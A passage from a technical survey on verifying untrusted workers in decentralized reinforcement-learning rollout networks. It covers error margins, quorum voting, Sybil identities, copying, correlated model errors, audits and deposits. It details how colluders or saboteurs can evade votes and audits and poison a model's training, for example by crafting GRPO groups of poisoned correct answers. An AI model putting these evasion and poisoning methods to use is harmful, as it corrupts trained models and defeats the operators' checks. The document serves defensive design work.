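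A dishonest worker could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that if the second machine follows *n* decisions, the first can choose among 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions of the result. They think this gives the worker too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor in a trained model, but leave a full analysis to later work.

### Allowing each operation a margin of error

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard kernels and allows each operation's result to vary within a limit. One worker does the task, and another can challenge the result. If it does, the two search for the first operation whose results differ by more than the limit, much as in Verde. The challenger's share of the search takes 0.39–1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model.

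They use two kinds of limit. The first comes from the theory of rounding. If a computer adds *n* numbers *x<sub>i</sub>* one after another, the error is at most

γ × Σ |*x<sub>i</sub>*|, with γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*),

where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in FP32. For 4,096 numbers whose sizes add up to 1,000, the limit is about 0.24. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a version that holds with more than 99.9% probability is much tighter, at about 0.015. The second kind of limit comes from measuring each operation on four types of GPU and tripling the largest differences. For language models, the measured errors were 100–1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

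If a disputed result exceeds the theoretical limit, the worker who submitted it loses. If it doesn't, a committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured limit. The final decision can therefore depend on an honest majority, which refereed delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. But each member repeats only one operation, so the coordinator can use a larger committee and include workers with weak machines.

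Yao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a model choose a particular wrong token by changing intermediate values within the limits. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded against the tighter theoretical limit, and none succeeded against the measured limit. Tests on 1,000 honest inputs produced no false alarms.

This result is less reassuring for rollouts than it appears, because the attacks aimed at tokens chosen from across the whole vocabulary, most of them far behind the leading token. Even the failed attacks on Qwen3 under the strictest measured limit narrowed the gap by about 0.8 nats on average, which would be enough to swap the top two tokens when the gap between them is smaller than that. If near ties are as common as Cooper and colleagues found in other models, roughly one token in ten could be open to such a swap.

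Honest workers can also choose different tokens while staying within the limits. In tests of two Llama models, *MarginGate* (2026) found that the alternative token was among the top two about 94% of the time and always among the top three. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near ties, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. But two workers can disagree about whether a gap is small enough for the rule to apply. With a cut-off of 0.1 nats, one may compute a gap of 0.099 and apply the rule, while the other computes 0.101 and takes the leading token. If gaps near 0.1 are as common as gaps near zero, this will happen about as often as the disagreements the rule was meant to prevent.

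A coordinator that allows a margin of error should have the second worker do a teacher-forced recheck, so that an honest difference at a near tie does not affect the later tokens.

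## How colluding workers defeat a quorum

A quorum treats matching results as separate pieces of evidence. This is justified only if the replicas are independent, meaning that learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong. If each replica is wrong with probability *f* and the errors have a correlation of *r*, two replicas are both wrong with probability

*f*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *f*(1 − *f*).

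If two replicas are each wrong on 1% of tasks (*f* = 1%) and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1 task in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 11 in 10,000. With a correlation of 1, the second replica adds no information, and both are wrong on 100 in 10,000.

Majority voting, iterative redundancy and credibility scores multiply error probabilities as if the errors were independent. The formula *f*<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2*f*) also holds for a group of workers that always returns the same false result, but only if the coordinator chooses workers at random.

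Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009), in *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, cite an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 for BOINC when two results must match. That figure is the maximum error rate per accepted result that Kondo and colleagues calculated for a project with 1,000 jobs, to keep the chance of any error to at most 1%. They squared their measured average error rate of 0.2% and got 4 in a million, which meets the target. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and is not a count of errors that BOINC accepted.

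Replicas can fail to be independent for several reasons:

- Operators agree to return the same false result.
- One operator runs several workers under different names, known as Sybil identities.
- A worker copies another worker's result instead of computing its own.
- Workers share a fault that nobody planned, such as the same bug, the same compressed model or the same commercial provider.

### How many tasks one operator captures

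Suppose one operator controls a share *p* of the identities on a network, and the coordinator assigns *n* replicas of each task at random. The operator captures a task if it holds more than half of the replicas, which has probability

Σ<sub>*j*>*n*/2</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>.

The table shows how many tasks out of 1,000 it captures on average, so 28 means a probability of 2.8%.

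| Identities the operator controls | 2 replicas | 3 replicas | 5 replicas | 7 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 90 | 216 | 163 | 126 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 60% | 360 | 648 | 683 | 710 |

When two workers run the same task, an operator must control both to get a false result accepted. Adding a third worker as a tie-breaker makes this easier, because the operator can then control any two of the three and outvote the honest one. The figures for two workers apply only if the coordinator drops tasks whose results disagree.

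Starting from three replicas, adding more reduces captures if the operator has less than half of the identities, increases them if it has more than half, and makes no difference at exactly half. Below half, the benefit depends heavily on the operator's share. Going from three replicas to seven cuts captured tasks by 90% if the operator has 10% of the identities, but only by 42% if it has 30%. At 30%, the coordinator would need about 30 replicas per task to keep captures below 1%.

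The formula treats each draw as independent, although a coordinator normally doesn't pick the same worker twice for a task. The difference is small on a large network. *A Maximum Independent Set Approach for Collusion Detection in Voting Pools* (Araujo, Domingues and Silaghi, 2011) gives the exact formula and applies it to 1,000 workers, of whom 200 collude. The exact formula predicts that the colluders will win 10.37% of three-worker votes, and a simulation gave 10.4%.

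In *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues simulated saboteurs who coordinate only some of the time. Of the 100 workers, 35 were saboteurs, who returned a wrong result for every task. The colluding rate was the probability that a saboteur returned the wrong result the group had agreed on rather than a random one. The coordinator accepted the first two results that matched. Random wrong results did little harm because they do not match each other, but more than 5% of accepted results were wrong once the colluding rate exceeded 0.4. If all 35 saboteurs always collude, the voting formula gives an error rate of 28%.

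Collusion also made the system faster, because matching false results ended votes sooner. As the colluding rate rose from 0 to 1, the number of finished tasks increased from about 2,500 to 3,200. Monitoring only the number of finished tasks could therefore make collusion look like an improvement.

### One operator with many names

These calculations depend on the operator's share of identities, which can be much larger than their share of the computers. Wong points out in *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* that projects often identify participants by an email or IP address. Both are easy to fabricate, so one person can carry out an attack that seems to need a large group.

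Suppose a network has 900 honest workers with one identity each. An attacker with 100 identities has 10% of the total and captures 28 tasks in 1,000 under a three-replica vote. With 386 identities it has 30% of the total and captures 216, and with 900 it has half of the total. The attacker may not need 900 computers, because inventing a result takes almost no computing. If the network gives each identity the same number of tasks, the attacker is limited only by the price of an identity and the honest work needed to keep it in good standing.

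An operator with several *Sybil* identities can also cheat without returning anything false. If two of them receive the same task, the operator can compute it once, submit the result twice and collect two payments. The training data is unharmed, but the coordinator has paid for a check that did not take place.

Most methods for filtering out malicious contributions assume that most participants are honest. *VISTA* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in a network open to anonymous workers. A coordinator can count identities but has no direct way to tell how many people are behind them.

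### Cheating only when sure to win

A saboteur that cheats on every task is easy to notice because it often loses the vote. If its group has 10% of the identities and each task has three replicas, the other two workers are both honest 81% of the time, and they outvote it. Silaghi and colleagues describe a more careful colluder, which contacts its partners when it receives a task and returns a false result only if the group holds a majority of the replicas. Otherwise it does the work honestly. A group using this strategy gets false results accepted on as many tasks as a group that always cheats, but never loses a vote.

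Their formula also covers colluders that let some opportunities pass. If each one tries to organise an attack with probability *s*, a group with a share *p* of the workers makes the coordinator accept a false result with probability

Σ<sub>*j*=*m*</sub><sup>2*m*−1</sup> C(2*m*−1, *j*) [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*j*</sup>] *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2*m*−1−*j*</sup>,

where *m* is the quorum. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *j* colluders on the task starts the attack, after which the others join.

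Silaghi and colleagues set *p* to 3.5% and *s* to 3.35%, based on the most error-prone machines that Kondo and colleagues measured. With these values and a quorum of two, saboteurs that cheat independently get about 4 false results accepted per million tasks, even if all their wrong answers match. Conditional colluders get about 240 accepted, or about 3,600 if they use every opportunity.

Honest workers then look faulty in the voting record. If colluders have 10% of the identities, two of them outvote an honest worker in 1% of its three-replica votes. After 100 votes, about 63% of honest workers will have lost at least once, while the colluders' records are perfect. A coordinator that bans workers for losing a vote would therefore remove honest ones. With only two replicas, the coordinator wouldn't see a disagreement, because colluders control a task only when both workers are colluders.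 Silaghi and colleagues therefore argue that exposing this attack takes at least three results per task.

Colluders can also take precautions against being tested. *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024), which describes a system for detecting collusion, assumes that colluders remember every task they have seen. If a task appears again, they suspect a test and return the correct result. In reinforcement learning, a repeated prompt alone would not reveal a test, because GRPO needs several attempts at each prompt, but a repeated prompt with the same checkpoint and sampling seed would.

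Araujo and colleagues designed colluders that avoid leaving a pattern. Each colluder tracks the partners it has cheated with and the partners they have cheated with. Two colluders outvote an honest worker only if no chain of earlier attacks connects them, while three colluders on the same task always cheat. None of the detection methods in the study worked well against this strategy, but the strategy greatly limits the damage colluders can do. A group of 200 can win fewer than 200 two-against-one votes. After that, it can cheat only when it holds all three replicas of a task. On a network of 1,000 workers, this happens in 0.8% of tasks, while the group holds two or more replicas in 10.4%.

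### Large groups and small groups

In *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, Canon, Jeannot and Weissman simulated a BOINC project with 2,000 workers, using records of when real volunteers' computers were available. The server gave each job to four workers at first and accepted a result when three agreed, adding workers if necessary, up to a total of ten. When 40% of workers always colluded, up to 30% of accepted results were wrong.

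They also compared groups that returned the same number of false results overall. A group made up of 10% of the workers that cheated on every task did less harm than a group of 40% that cheated on a quarter of its tasks. For a quorum of three, the voting formula gives 0.9% wrong results for the small group and 7.9% for the large one. The large group does more harm because its members are assigned the same task far more often.

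A dishonest majority can do only limited damage if it is split into groups that don't cooperate. In one simulation, eight groups each had 10% of the workers and colluded a quarter of the time, while the remaining 20% of workers belonged to no group. Only about 3% of accepted results were wrong, because false results from different groups did not match. More of the false results were accepted when groups cooperated.

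Watanabe and colleagues explain how a group of colluders can grow large. If colluders contact each other directly, each has to know its partners, which keeps groups small. If they instead look up the agreed false result on a shared server, workers can join without knowing anyone else in the group. A colluder could also use the server to check how many others have reported receiving the same task.

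### Copied answers

A worker can copy another worker's result without that worker's cooperation if it can read the result before submitting its own. The copier does not have to do the task, and the coordinator counts two votes although only one worker did any computing.

Suppose workers get 5% of results wrong when they do the work themselves, and all wrong results for a task match. Two independent workers will then agree on a wrong result in 0.25% of tasks. If the second worker always copies the first, they will agree on a wrong result in 5% of tasks, 20 times as many. Most copied results will be correct, so the copier looks reliable. If it copies from a saboteur, it gives the saboteur a second vote, even though the two have never been in contact.

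How easily workers can copy each other's results depends on where those results are stored. According to Templar Research, Grail keeps checkpoints and rollouts in one shared storage service. Grail doesn't use a quorum, but a network that combined one with shared storage would have to stop workers from reading each other's files before the vote closed. BOINC gives credit to late results that match the accepted one, which would also reward copying if the accepted result were public.

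Copying and collusion can affect checks as well as rollouts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coalition of checkers in VeriLLM could invent matching internal values for the model. Making each checker commit to its values stops it from changing them later, but the checkers can still agree on them beforehand.

### Faults that nobody planned

Canon and colleagues use "collusion" for any matching errors, including those caused by a virus or a faulty unofficial version of a program, like the one that worried Einstein@Home's volunteers.

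Suppose 30% of workers independently install the same 4-bit version of the model because it fits on cheaper GPUs. If they also use the same kernels and the coordinator's sampling seed, they return the same text. The table of captured tasks then applies to them as it would to one operator with 30% of the identities, so they win 216 of every 1,000 three-replica votes. Workers that forward their tasks to the same commercial provider cause the same problem. If all three workers on a task do this, their results come from a single source, and any fault at the provider appears in all three.

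Using different models doesn't necessarily make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two closely related Llama models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Models agreed more on their errors if they had the same developer or architecture or were similar in size, and more accurate models also tended to agree more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes, and their errors correlated at 0.74–0.82. Some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data, which complicates the comparison.

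These studies compare answers, not complete texts, so they matter most when a coordinator has several workers' models judge a rollout or vote on its reward. Different models would rarely produce the same thousand tokens by accident, but they could easily approve the same wrong answer. Two or three such judges would therefore be much less reliable than the voting formula suggests.

A shared random seed can also link errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's errors on different questions tended to occur together. Ali found no detectable pattern when answers were drawn independently, but found one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A coordinator that reuses one seed for many tasks may therefore get related errors across those tasks, even if each vote looks sound on its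 own.

### Abusing a good record

Adaptive replication gives a dishonest worker a reason to behave well at first. Suppose a worker has *N* validated results, and the coordinator replicates its tasks with probability 10/*N* once *N* passes 10. The worker needs about 500 honest tasks to reach *N* = 100, when the coordinator checks only one task in ten. If the worker then starts cheating on every task, the coordinator accepts an average of nine false results before the first check.

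When the check comes, the coordinator resets the worker's count or bans the worker. The operator can then register a new name and start again. Short cycles work best for the operator. After about 50 honest tasks, the worker reaches *N* = 30 and gets an average of two false results accepted before a check, or about 4% of its output. If it waits until *N* = 100, that share falls below 2%. At grail's usual rate for one GPU, 50 rollouts take less than three minutes.

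This calculation assumes that an honest worker receives the other replica. If a colluding partner receives it, the two can return the same false result, and the check raises the cheating worker's count instead of ending it. Two colluders can also validate each other's early tasks, although random assignment makes this rare unless the group is large.

Anderson writes that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. This holds for workers whose behaviour is steady, but a worker's past record cannot predict a deliberate change. The error rates of honest machines also change. Kondo and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the machines that returned errors in one period had returned none in the period before. A machine could also go 96 hours without an error and then fail on several per cent of its jobs.

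Keeping records did better in a simulation by Watanabe and colleagues. A credibility-based vote kept the error rate below 5% at every colluding rate, even with 35% saboteurs. But these saboteurs cheated at a constant rate from the start, and the coordinator permanently banned them after they lost a vote. The simulation did not cover a worker that waits until the coordinator trusts it before cheating, or one that returns under a new name after a ban.

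Araujo and colleagues tested conditional colluders that changed identity after each attack. When these colluders made up 20% of workers, the coordinator discarded up to about 2.5 votes for every vote they cast under two of the detection methods, because the colluders had shifted much of the blame to honest workers. In a larger test, where identities were fixed and another 20% of workers made random errors, the coordinator discarded only 0.33–0.4 votes for every vote the colluders cast.

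### Why rollouts are especially exposed

Honest workers' rollouts match because the workers share a sampling seed, but colluders can use the same seed to make false rollouts match. Two of them can run the same small model with that seed and get the same false text without exchanging a message about the task. Two identical rollouts of a thousand tokens would be a clear sign of copying or collusion if there were no shared seed, but the coordinator expects honest workers who share a seed to produce identical rollouts.

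Colluders who cheat only when they hold a majority need to learn who else has the task. They could learn this from a public task list, or from a public rule for assigning tasks, such as the one INTELLECT-2 used to derive prompts partly from a worker's address. INTELLECT-2 did not use quorums, but if a similar rule assigned replicas, an operator could work out in advance which of its identities would share a task. It could also generate many addresses and register only those that would be assigned together.

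Grouping workers by GPU model also makes colluding workers more likely to be assigned the same task. In the earlier example, an operator runs 50 of a network's 1,000 workers, all with the same GPU model. If the coordinator picks three workers from the whole network and one belongs to the operator, there is a 10% chance that at least one of the other two does too. That chance rises to 43% if the coordinator picks only from the 200 workers with that GPU model, and to 75% if the group has only 100 workers. The operator can therefore improve its chances by choosing a GPU model that few other workers use.

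The effect on training depends on how the coordinator divides up GRPO groups. INTELLECT-2's batch has 256 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 4,096 rollouts. If the coordinator assigns each attempt separately to three workers, an operator with 10% of the identities captures about 115 rollouts, spread over about 93 of the 256 groups. Each false reward shifts the scores of the other attempts in its group.

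The coordinator could instead give all 16 attempts to the same three workers, which makes it easier to keep their batch sizes equal. The operator would then capture only about seven groups, but it would control every answer in them. In each group, it could submit eight correct answers that contain poison and eight clean answers that are wrong. Every poisoned answer would then have an advantage of +1 and every clean one −1. Recomputing the rewards would not reveal the attack, because all 16 would be accurate.

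## Assigning and auditing tasks so that collusion fails

Colluders win a vote when enough of them receive the same task and know that they share it. A coordinator can make this harder by hiding who has which task. It can also look for colluders in the record of past votes, or check results directly instead of counting votes.

### Hiding the assignments

The coordinator should draw the workers for each task at random and tell each worker only about its own task. Others should be able to check the draw afterwards, because a dishonest coordinator could favour accomplices. Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, whose output nobody can predict but anyone can check. If the published assignments differ from the function's output, whoever made them loses a deposit.

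To stop workers from copying each other's results, the coordinator can require commitment before disclosure:

1. Each worker finishes its rollout and combines it with its own identity and a secret random number.
2. It submits only a hash of the combination.
3. Once all the hashes are in, the workers reveal their rollouts and secret numbers.
4. The coordinator recomputes the hashes and rejects any rollout that does not fit.

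A worker can't change its rollout after step 2, and until step 3 it sees only other workers' hashes. Including the worker's identity in the hash stops it from submitting another worker's hash as its own. The secret number in the hash matters when the result is short, such as a reward of 0 or 1, because other workers could otherwise hash both possible values and see which one matches.

Commitment does not stop workers from colluding if they agree on a result beforehand. An operator who runs several identities can also compare their tasks, no matter how well the coordinator hides the assignments.

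Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, removes part of this advantage by having the coordinator send out the second copy of a task only after the first result is in. A colluder must then decide whether to cheat before anyone knows who will get the second copy. If 5% of workers collude and both copies go out together, colluders hold both in 0.25% of tasks and can cheat on those without risk. If the copies go out in turn, each time a colluder cheats on the first copy, there is a 95% chance that the second goes to an honest worker.

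The coordinator then doesn't need to copy every task. To catch half of all cheating attempts when 5% of workers collude, it has to copy 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of them. At that rate, a worker that cheats ten times has a 99.9% chance of being caught at least once.

The drawback is that the two rollouts take twice as long as one. The trainer could use the first rollout without waiting for the second. This is acceptable if the coordinator is worried only about workers that skip work to save effort, because the coordinator can withhold their pay later. If the two rollouts differ, the coordinator should use a trusted machine or a referee such as Verde's to find out which is wrong.

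### Finding colluders in past votes

Colluders who outvote honest workers leave a trace in the record of who agreed with whom. Staab (2010), in *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources*, counts the votes that each pair of workers took part in together, *n*, and the votes in which both were on the same side, *y*. The pair's estimated agreement rate is

(*y* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

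A clustering program then groups workers that often agree with one another. If fewer than half of the workers collude, the largest group is the honest one, and everyone else is a suspect. Colluders can't break up this group, because two honest workers return the same correct result whatever the others do.

Staab simulated 100 workers, 10 of them colluders, with three workers per task. When the colluders cheated on every task, about four shared votes per pair of workers were enough to identify all of them. When they cheated only if they held a majority, it took about 60. Such a colluder disagrees with an honest worker only if the third worker on the task is also a colluder. This happens in about 10% of their shared votes, so four votes usually contain no disagreement, while 60 contain about six.

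The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of workers. A hundred workers form 4,950 pairs, and each three-worker vote covers three pairs, so covering every pair 60 times takes 99,000 tasks. With 1,000 workers, the same coverage takes about 10 million tasks, or more than 2,400 of INTELLECT-2's training steps, and many workers would have left or changed their names by then.

Colluders can also avoid detection by cheating only when they hold every replica of a task, because no honest worker can then return a different result. If they control 10% of the workers and each task has three replicas, they hold all three in 0.1% of tasks, compared with a majority in 2.8%. Colluders who want to avoid detection therefore have to cheat much less, even if none are ever caught. Staab suggests varying the number of replicas so that colluders can't tell whether they hold all of them.

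SERENE, the system from Esmaeili and Mtibaa, is meant to work even when most workers collude. It starts with a cheap test for whether there is any collusion:

1. The coordinator stores some past tasks with the results it received.
2. At regular intervals, it sends one of them to three workers that have not done it before.
3. If two or more workers agree on a result that differs from the earlier majority, it concludes that some workers are colluding.

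It then has to find out who they are:

1. It runs more votes until every pair of workers has shared eight, and divides the workers into two groups by how often they agreed.
2. It collects tasks on which members of both groups returned the same result. It treats these results as correct, because colluders would not have shared a false one with honest workers.
3. It gives these tasks to new workers, three at a time from the same group. Three colluders believe they control the vote and may return a false result, which exposes their group.

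Esmaeili and Mtibaa simulated 20 workers, of whom 10–90% were colluders that cheated only when they held a majority, and then only some of the time. SERENE detected the collusion with at least 98% accuracy. Detection took 35 repeated tasks or fewer in half of the cases, and never more than 90. Its accuracy in naming the colluders, which counts both missed colluders and falsely accused workers as errors, stayed above 80%. Staab's method scored zero once colluders were in the majority, because it treats the largest group as honest.

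SERENE succeeds against a colluding majority because colluders sometimes return correct results. If 18 of 20 workers collude at every opportunity, they return a correct result only when both honest workers are on the task. Only 18 of the 1,140 possible groups of three, or 1.6%, include both honest workers, so the coordinator would find few tasks to use as tests.

SERENE repeats a task only with workers that haven't done it before, so a colluder can't recognise the test from its own memory. But identities run by one operator could share a list of the tasks they have seen. The coordinator would still notice the collusion, because honest workers would contradict an earlier false majority. It would have trouble identifying the colluders, though, because they would recognise the test tasks and answer them correctly.

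Honest workers on a rollout network can also disagree. If workers with A100s all return one text and workers with H100s all return another, SERENE would report collusion because each group agrees internally and disagrees with the other. A coordinator can therefore use either method only among workers whose honest results match. Both methods also assume that the set of workers stays the same.

### Workers that test one another

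In Goodrich's main scheme, each worker first completes a task and commits to the result. The coordinator then gives one worker's task to another, who acts as a tester, and compares their results. An honest tester exposes any false result without waiting for a pattern to build up, but a colluding tester can confirm a partner's false result.

With 1,000 workers, of whom at most 50 collude, the scheme takes three rounds of tests:

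1. The coordinator arranges the workers in 250 rings of four, and each worker tests the next one in its ring. It sets aside every ring with a mismatch, of which there are at most 50. In each of the others, either all four workers are honest or all four collude. At most 12 rings can consist entirely of colluders.
2. Each remaining ring tests four others, chosen by placing the rings in four random circular orders. However the colluders are distributed, at least 88 of the 200 rings will almost certainly be linked in both directions by chains of passed tests. All the rings in such a block are of the same kind. The colluders have at most 12 rings, so the block must be honest.
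3. The coordinator now knows about 350 honest workers. Two hundred of them test the workers it set aside, and the others test one member of each ring that is still in doubt.

The random links prevent colluders from surrounding a large part of the network and cutting it off. The probability that links among 200 rings lack the property this requires is below *e*<sup>−50</sup>. When up to 10% of workers collude, Goodrich's version takes five rounds, and each group of workers tests eight others.

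This certainty requires up to six test copies of a task in addition to the original in the first version, and up to 12 in the second. With 5% colluders, a vote that accepts the first four matching results uses about 4.2 replicas on average and accepts a false result in about one task in 5,200. Goodrich recommends test graphs only where a single undetected cheat would do too much harm, as in some medical calculations. One false rollout in 5,200 would rarely do that much harm, and test graphs would make the rollouts wait for three more generations.

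The guarantee also excludes traitors, Goodrich's term for workers that return correct results for their own tasks but confirm their partners' false ones. The conditional colluders of the previous section can behave this way. With *k* traitors, any scheme that always finds every false result needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to *k*. Test graphs are therefore better suited to catching lazy workers that skip the computation than an operator with many identities, who can make some of them traitors.

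### Making cheating unprofitable

The coordinator can instead audit some results itself and penalise workers that fail. Suppose a false rollout saves its worker an amount *g*, the coordinator audits a share *q* of rollouts, and a worker that fails an audit loses *L*. Cheating loses money on average if

*g* < *q* × *L*.

If a worker saves 0.6 cents by not generating a rollout, and a failed audit costs it only the 1-cent payment for that rollout, the coordinator has to audit more than 60% of rollouts. If the worker also forfeits its pay for 199 earlier rollouts, it loses $2, and auditing just over 0.3% is enough. If audits detect only half of false rollouts, the coordinator has to audit twice as many. Colluders gain nothing by agreeing with each other, because the audit doesn't judge a rollout by majority vote.

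*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013) extends this reasoning to colluding groups. In its model, the members of a group either all cheat, or one does the task and the others copy its result. With probability *q*, the coordinator checks all the results for a task, pays the honest workers and fines the cheaters. Otherwise it accepts the majority result.

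How much it has to check depends on whom it pays when it doesn't. Let *c* be the cost of doing the task once, *w* the payment, *F* the fine and *k* the size of the group. If the coordinator pays everyone, honesty is the best choice when

*q* > *c* / (*k*(*w* + *F*)).

If it pays only the majority, the condition is

*q* > (*kw* + *c*) / (*k*(2*w* + *F*)).

The table uses a cost of 0.6 cents, a payment of 1 cent and a fine of 9 cents.

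| Who gets paid when there is no audit | Audits needed, single worker | Audits needed, group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 0.6% |
| Only the majority | 14.5% | 9.6% |

A large colluding group needs less auditing than a single worker because cheating saves the group only one computation, while every member pays the fine. The coordinator doesn't know how large the groups are, so it has to audit as much as it would for a single worker. Paying only the workers in the majority requires more audits because an honest worker who expects the others to cheat would lose its pay by disagreeing with them. BOINC's practice of giving credit only for results that agree with the accepted one has the same effect.

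Fernández Anta and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small probability of checking can be enough, but only for volunteers whose computing costs them nothing. With *c* = 0, the first condition holds for any *q* above zero. Paid workers pay for their electricity and hardware, so the thresholds in the table apply to them. In both cases, if the coordinator can choose the number of workers per task, one is enough, because adding replicas raises the cost without making workers more honest.

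A later version, *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Crowdsourcing Computation under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015), simulated paid workers under the rule that pays workers in the majority. For a wide range of costs and payments, both the coordinator and the workers did best when nobody cheated, even if colluders departed from the strategy the model predicted. This version assumes that colluders are a minority. Both versions assume that checking a result takes less work than producing it and that honest workers never make mistakes.

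### Unpaid earnings as a deposit

A fine works only if the coordinator can collect it, which is difficult with anonymous workers. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose delaying each payment by several days, so that a worker always has earnings to lose. They designed the system for a market in model output, but a rollout network could use the same rule.

A worker that returns 2,000 results a day and waits seven days for its pay has 14,000 pending payments to lose. If it gains a full payment from each false result, and an audit catches a false result 90% of the time, auditing one result in 12,600 is just enough to deter cheating. With a safety factor of two, the coordinator audits one in 6,300, or about one every three days. A worker that returns ten times as many results has ten times as much to lose, so it still needs only about one audit every three days.

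The worker must not know in advance which results the coordinator will audit. In Lin and Zhang's design, a public random number selects them after the worker has delivered its results and the network has logged their receipt. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the coordinator can't secretly exempt workers it is colluding with.

Honest workers can also fail audits by mistake, and a large deposit makes each mistake expensive. In the example with one audit in 12,600, suppose that audits wrongly fail 1% of honest results. An honest worker then loses, on average,

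14,000 × (1/12,600) × 1% ≈ 1.1%

of its income. If honest workers accept a loss of at most 1%, no audit rate satisfies both them and the coordinator. Shortening the delay shrinks the deposit but requires more audits, and the two effects cancel out. With 90% detection, audits may fail at most 0.9% of honest results. A threshold that flags 1% of honest batches, the level Karvonen and colleagues used to report detection, would therefore be slightly too strict on honest workers. Lin and Zhang suggest appeals, human review and letting the auditor abstain in doubtful cases.

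### Where penalties fall short

Penalties deter cheating least when the substitute closely resembles the real model. If an audit detects an 8-bit model only 5% of the time, the penalty has to be 18 times as large as it would be with 90% detection. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) concludes that the deposit needed in such cases is often infeasible, and that networks then have to rely heavily on reputation.

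A worker that rarely cheats is also hard to deter. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, gives an example in which an auditor replays 10 of 200 records. If the worker falsified one record, the auditor finds it 5% of the time, and the penalty must be more than 19 times the worker's gain from going undetected. If it falsified ten, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. A saboteur may need only a few poisoned rollouts, so it can cheat rarely enough that audits seldom catch it.

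Auditing one rollout in 6,300 deters a worker that wants to save computing, but a saboteur willing to pay the fine could submit about 6,300 false rollouts on average before the first audit. That is more than the 4,096 in one of INTELLECT-2's batches. At 1 cent per rollout, the saboteur would forfeit $140. To limit a saboteur to about ten false rollouts, the coordinator would have to audit one rollout in ten and finish each audit before the trainer uses the rollout.

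**Workers may recognise the audit.** Sarmenta's spot-checks use tasks with known answers and assume that workers can't tell them from ordinary ones. Such tasks are hard to produce in large numbers, and colluders can spot reused ones by comparing the tasks they receive. If a worker recognises 80% of the checks and answers those correctly, only the remaining fifth can reveal cheating. Fifty passed checks then provide about as much evidence as ten that the worker could not recognise, so a coordinator that counts all fifty will trust the worker too early. Auditing ordinary rollouts after delivery avoids this problem because there is no special task to recognise. The coordinator can use a teacher-forced recheck, along with a replay if the task uses tools.

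**A banned operator can return under a new name.** Goodrich proposes copying a new worker's tasks more often at first and reducing the rate over about the first ten tasks. In Lin and Zhang's scheme, a new worker has no pending earnings, so the coordinator audits its first two results, then about 22% of results around the tenth and 2.2% around the hundredth. A worker that returns 2,000 results a day is audited about 21 times before its deposit is full. Each new name restarts this process, so changing names isn't profitable.

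Close auditing of new workers doesn't stop a saboteur. If audits miss one false result in ten, an attacker with 1,000 new identities can submit one false rollout from each and get about 100 accepted. When audits are imperfect, Lin and Zhang require an initial deposit, but it is only 11% of one payment. If workers are paid 1 cent per rollout, the attacker would lose about 900 deposits, worth about $1 in total. To guard against sabotage, a network needs a much higher price of entry, or a period in which it pays new workers but does not train on their rollouts.

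Someone also has to decide whether a worker failed. In *EigenAI* (2026), a network for model output, randomly chosen nodes recompute some results as a light check with no penalty. If someone formally disputes a result, a committee repeats the computation on protected hardware, and a two-thirds majority can take the worker's deposit. Committee members with larger deposits have more influence. This makes collusion more expensive, but the penalty still depends on a vote.

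### When most workers are dishonest

*Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works for any fixed share of dishonest workers below 100%, even if they all collude and know everything about the system except its future random choices. Earlier work on the same model tolerated at most one dishonest worker in 12, even for a simple chain of tasks.

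The method applies to computations made up of many tasks, some of which need the results of others. A trusted supervisor assigns the tasks, a trusted source supplies the input, and a trusted target receives the final results. The workers exchange intermediate results directly and check them. For each task, the supervisor appoints workers one after another, and each honest worker proceeds as follows:

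1. It checks the results of workers that had the same task shortly before. If one is correct, it keeps that result and computes nothing.
2. Otherwise, it checks the results of the tasks that its own task depends on.
3. If it finds a correct result for each of them, it does the task and passes on its own result. If not, it reports a failure.

No step uses voting, so a thousand matching false results have no more influence than one. The supervisor only needs to appoint enough workers that honest ones can pass correct results along. The table gives the number of workers needed for a single task to keep the chance of having no honest worker to at most one in a million.

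| Dishonest workers | Workers appointed | Average number tried until the first honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 28 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 132 | 10 |

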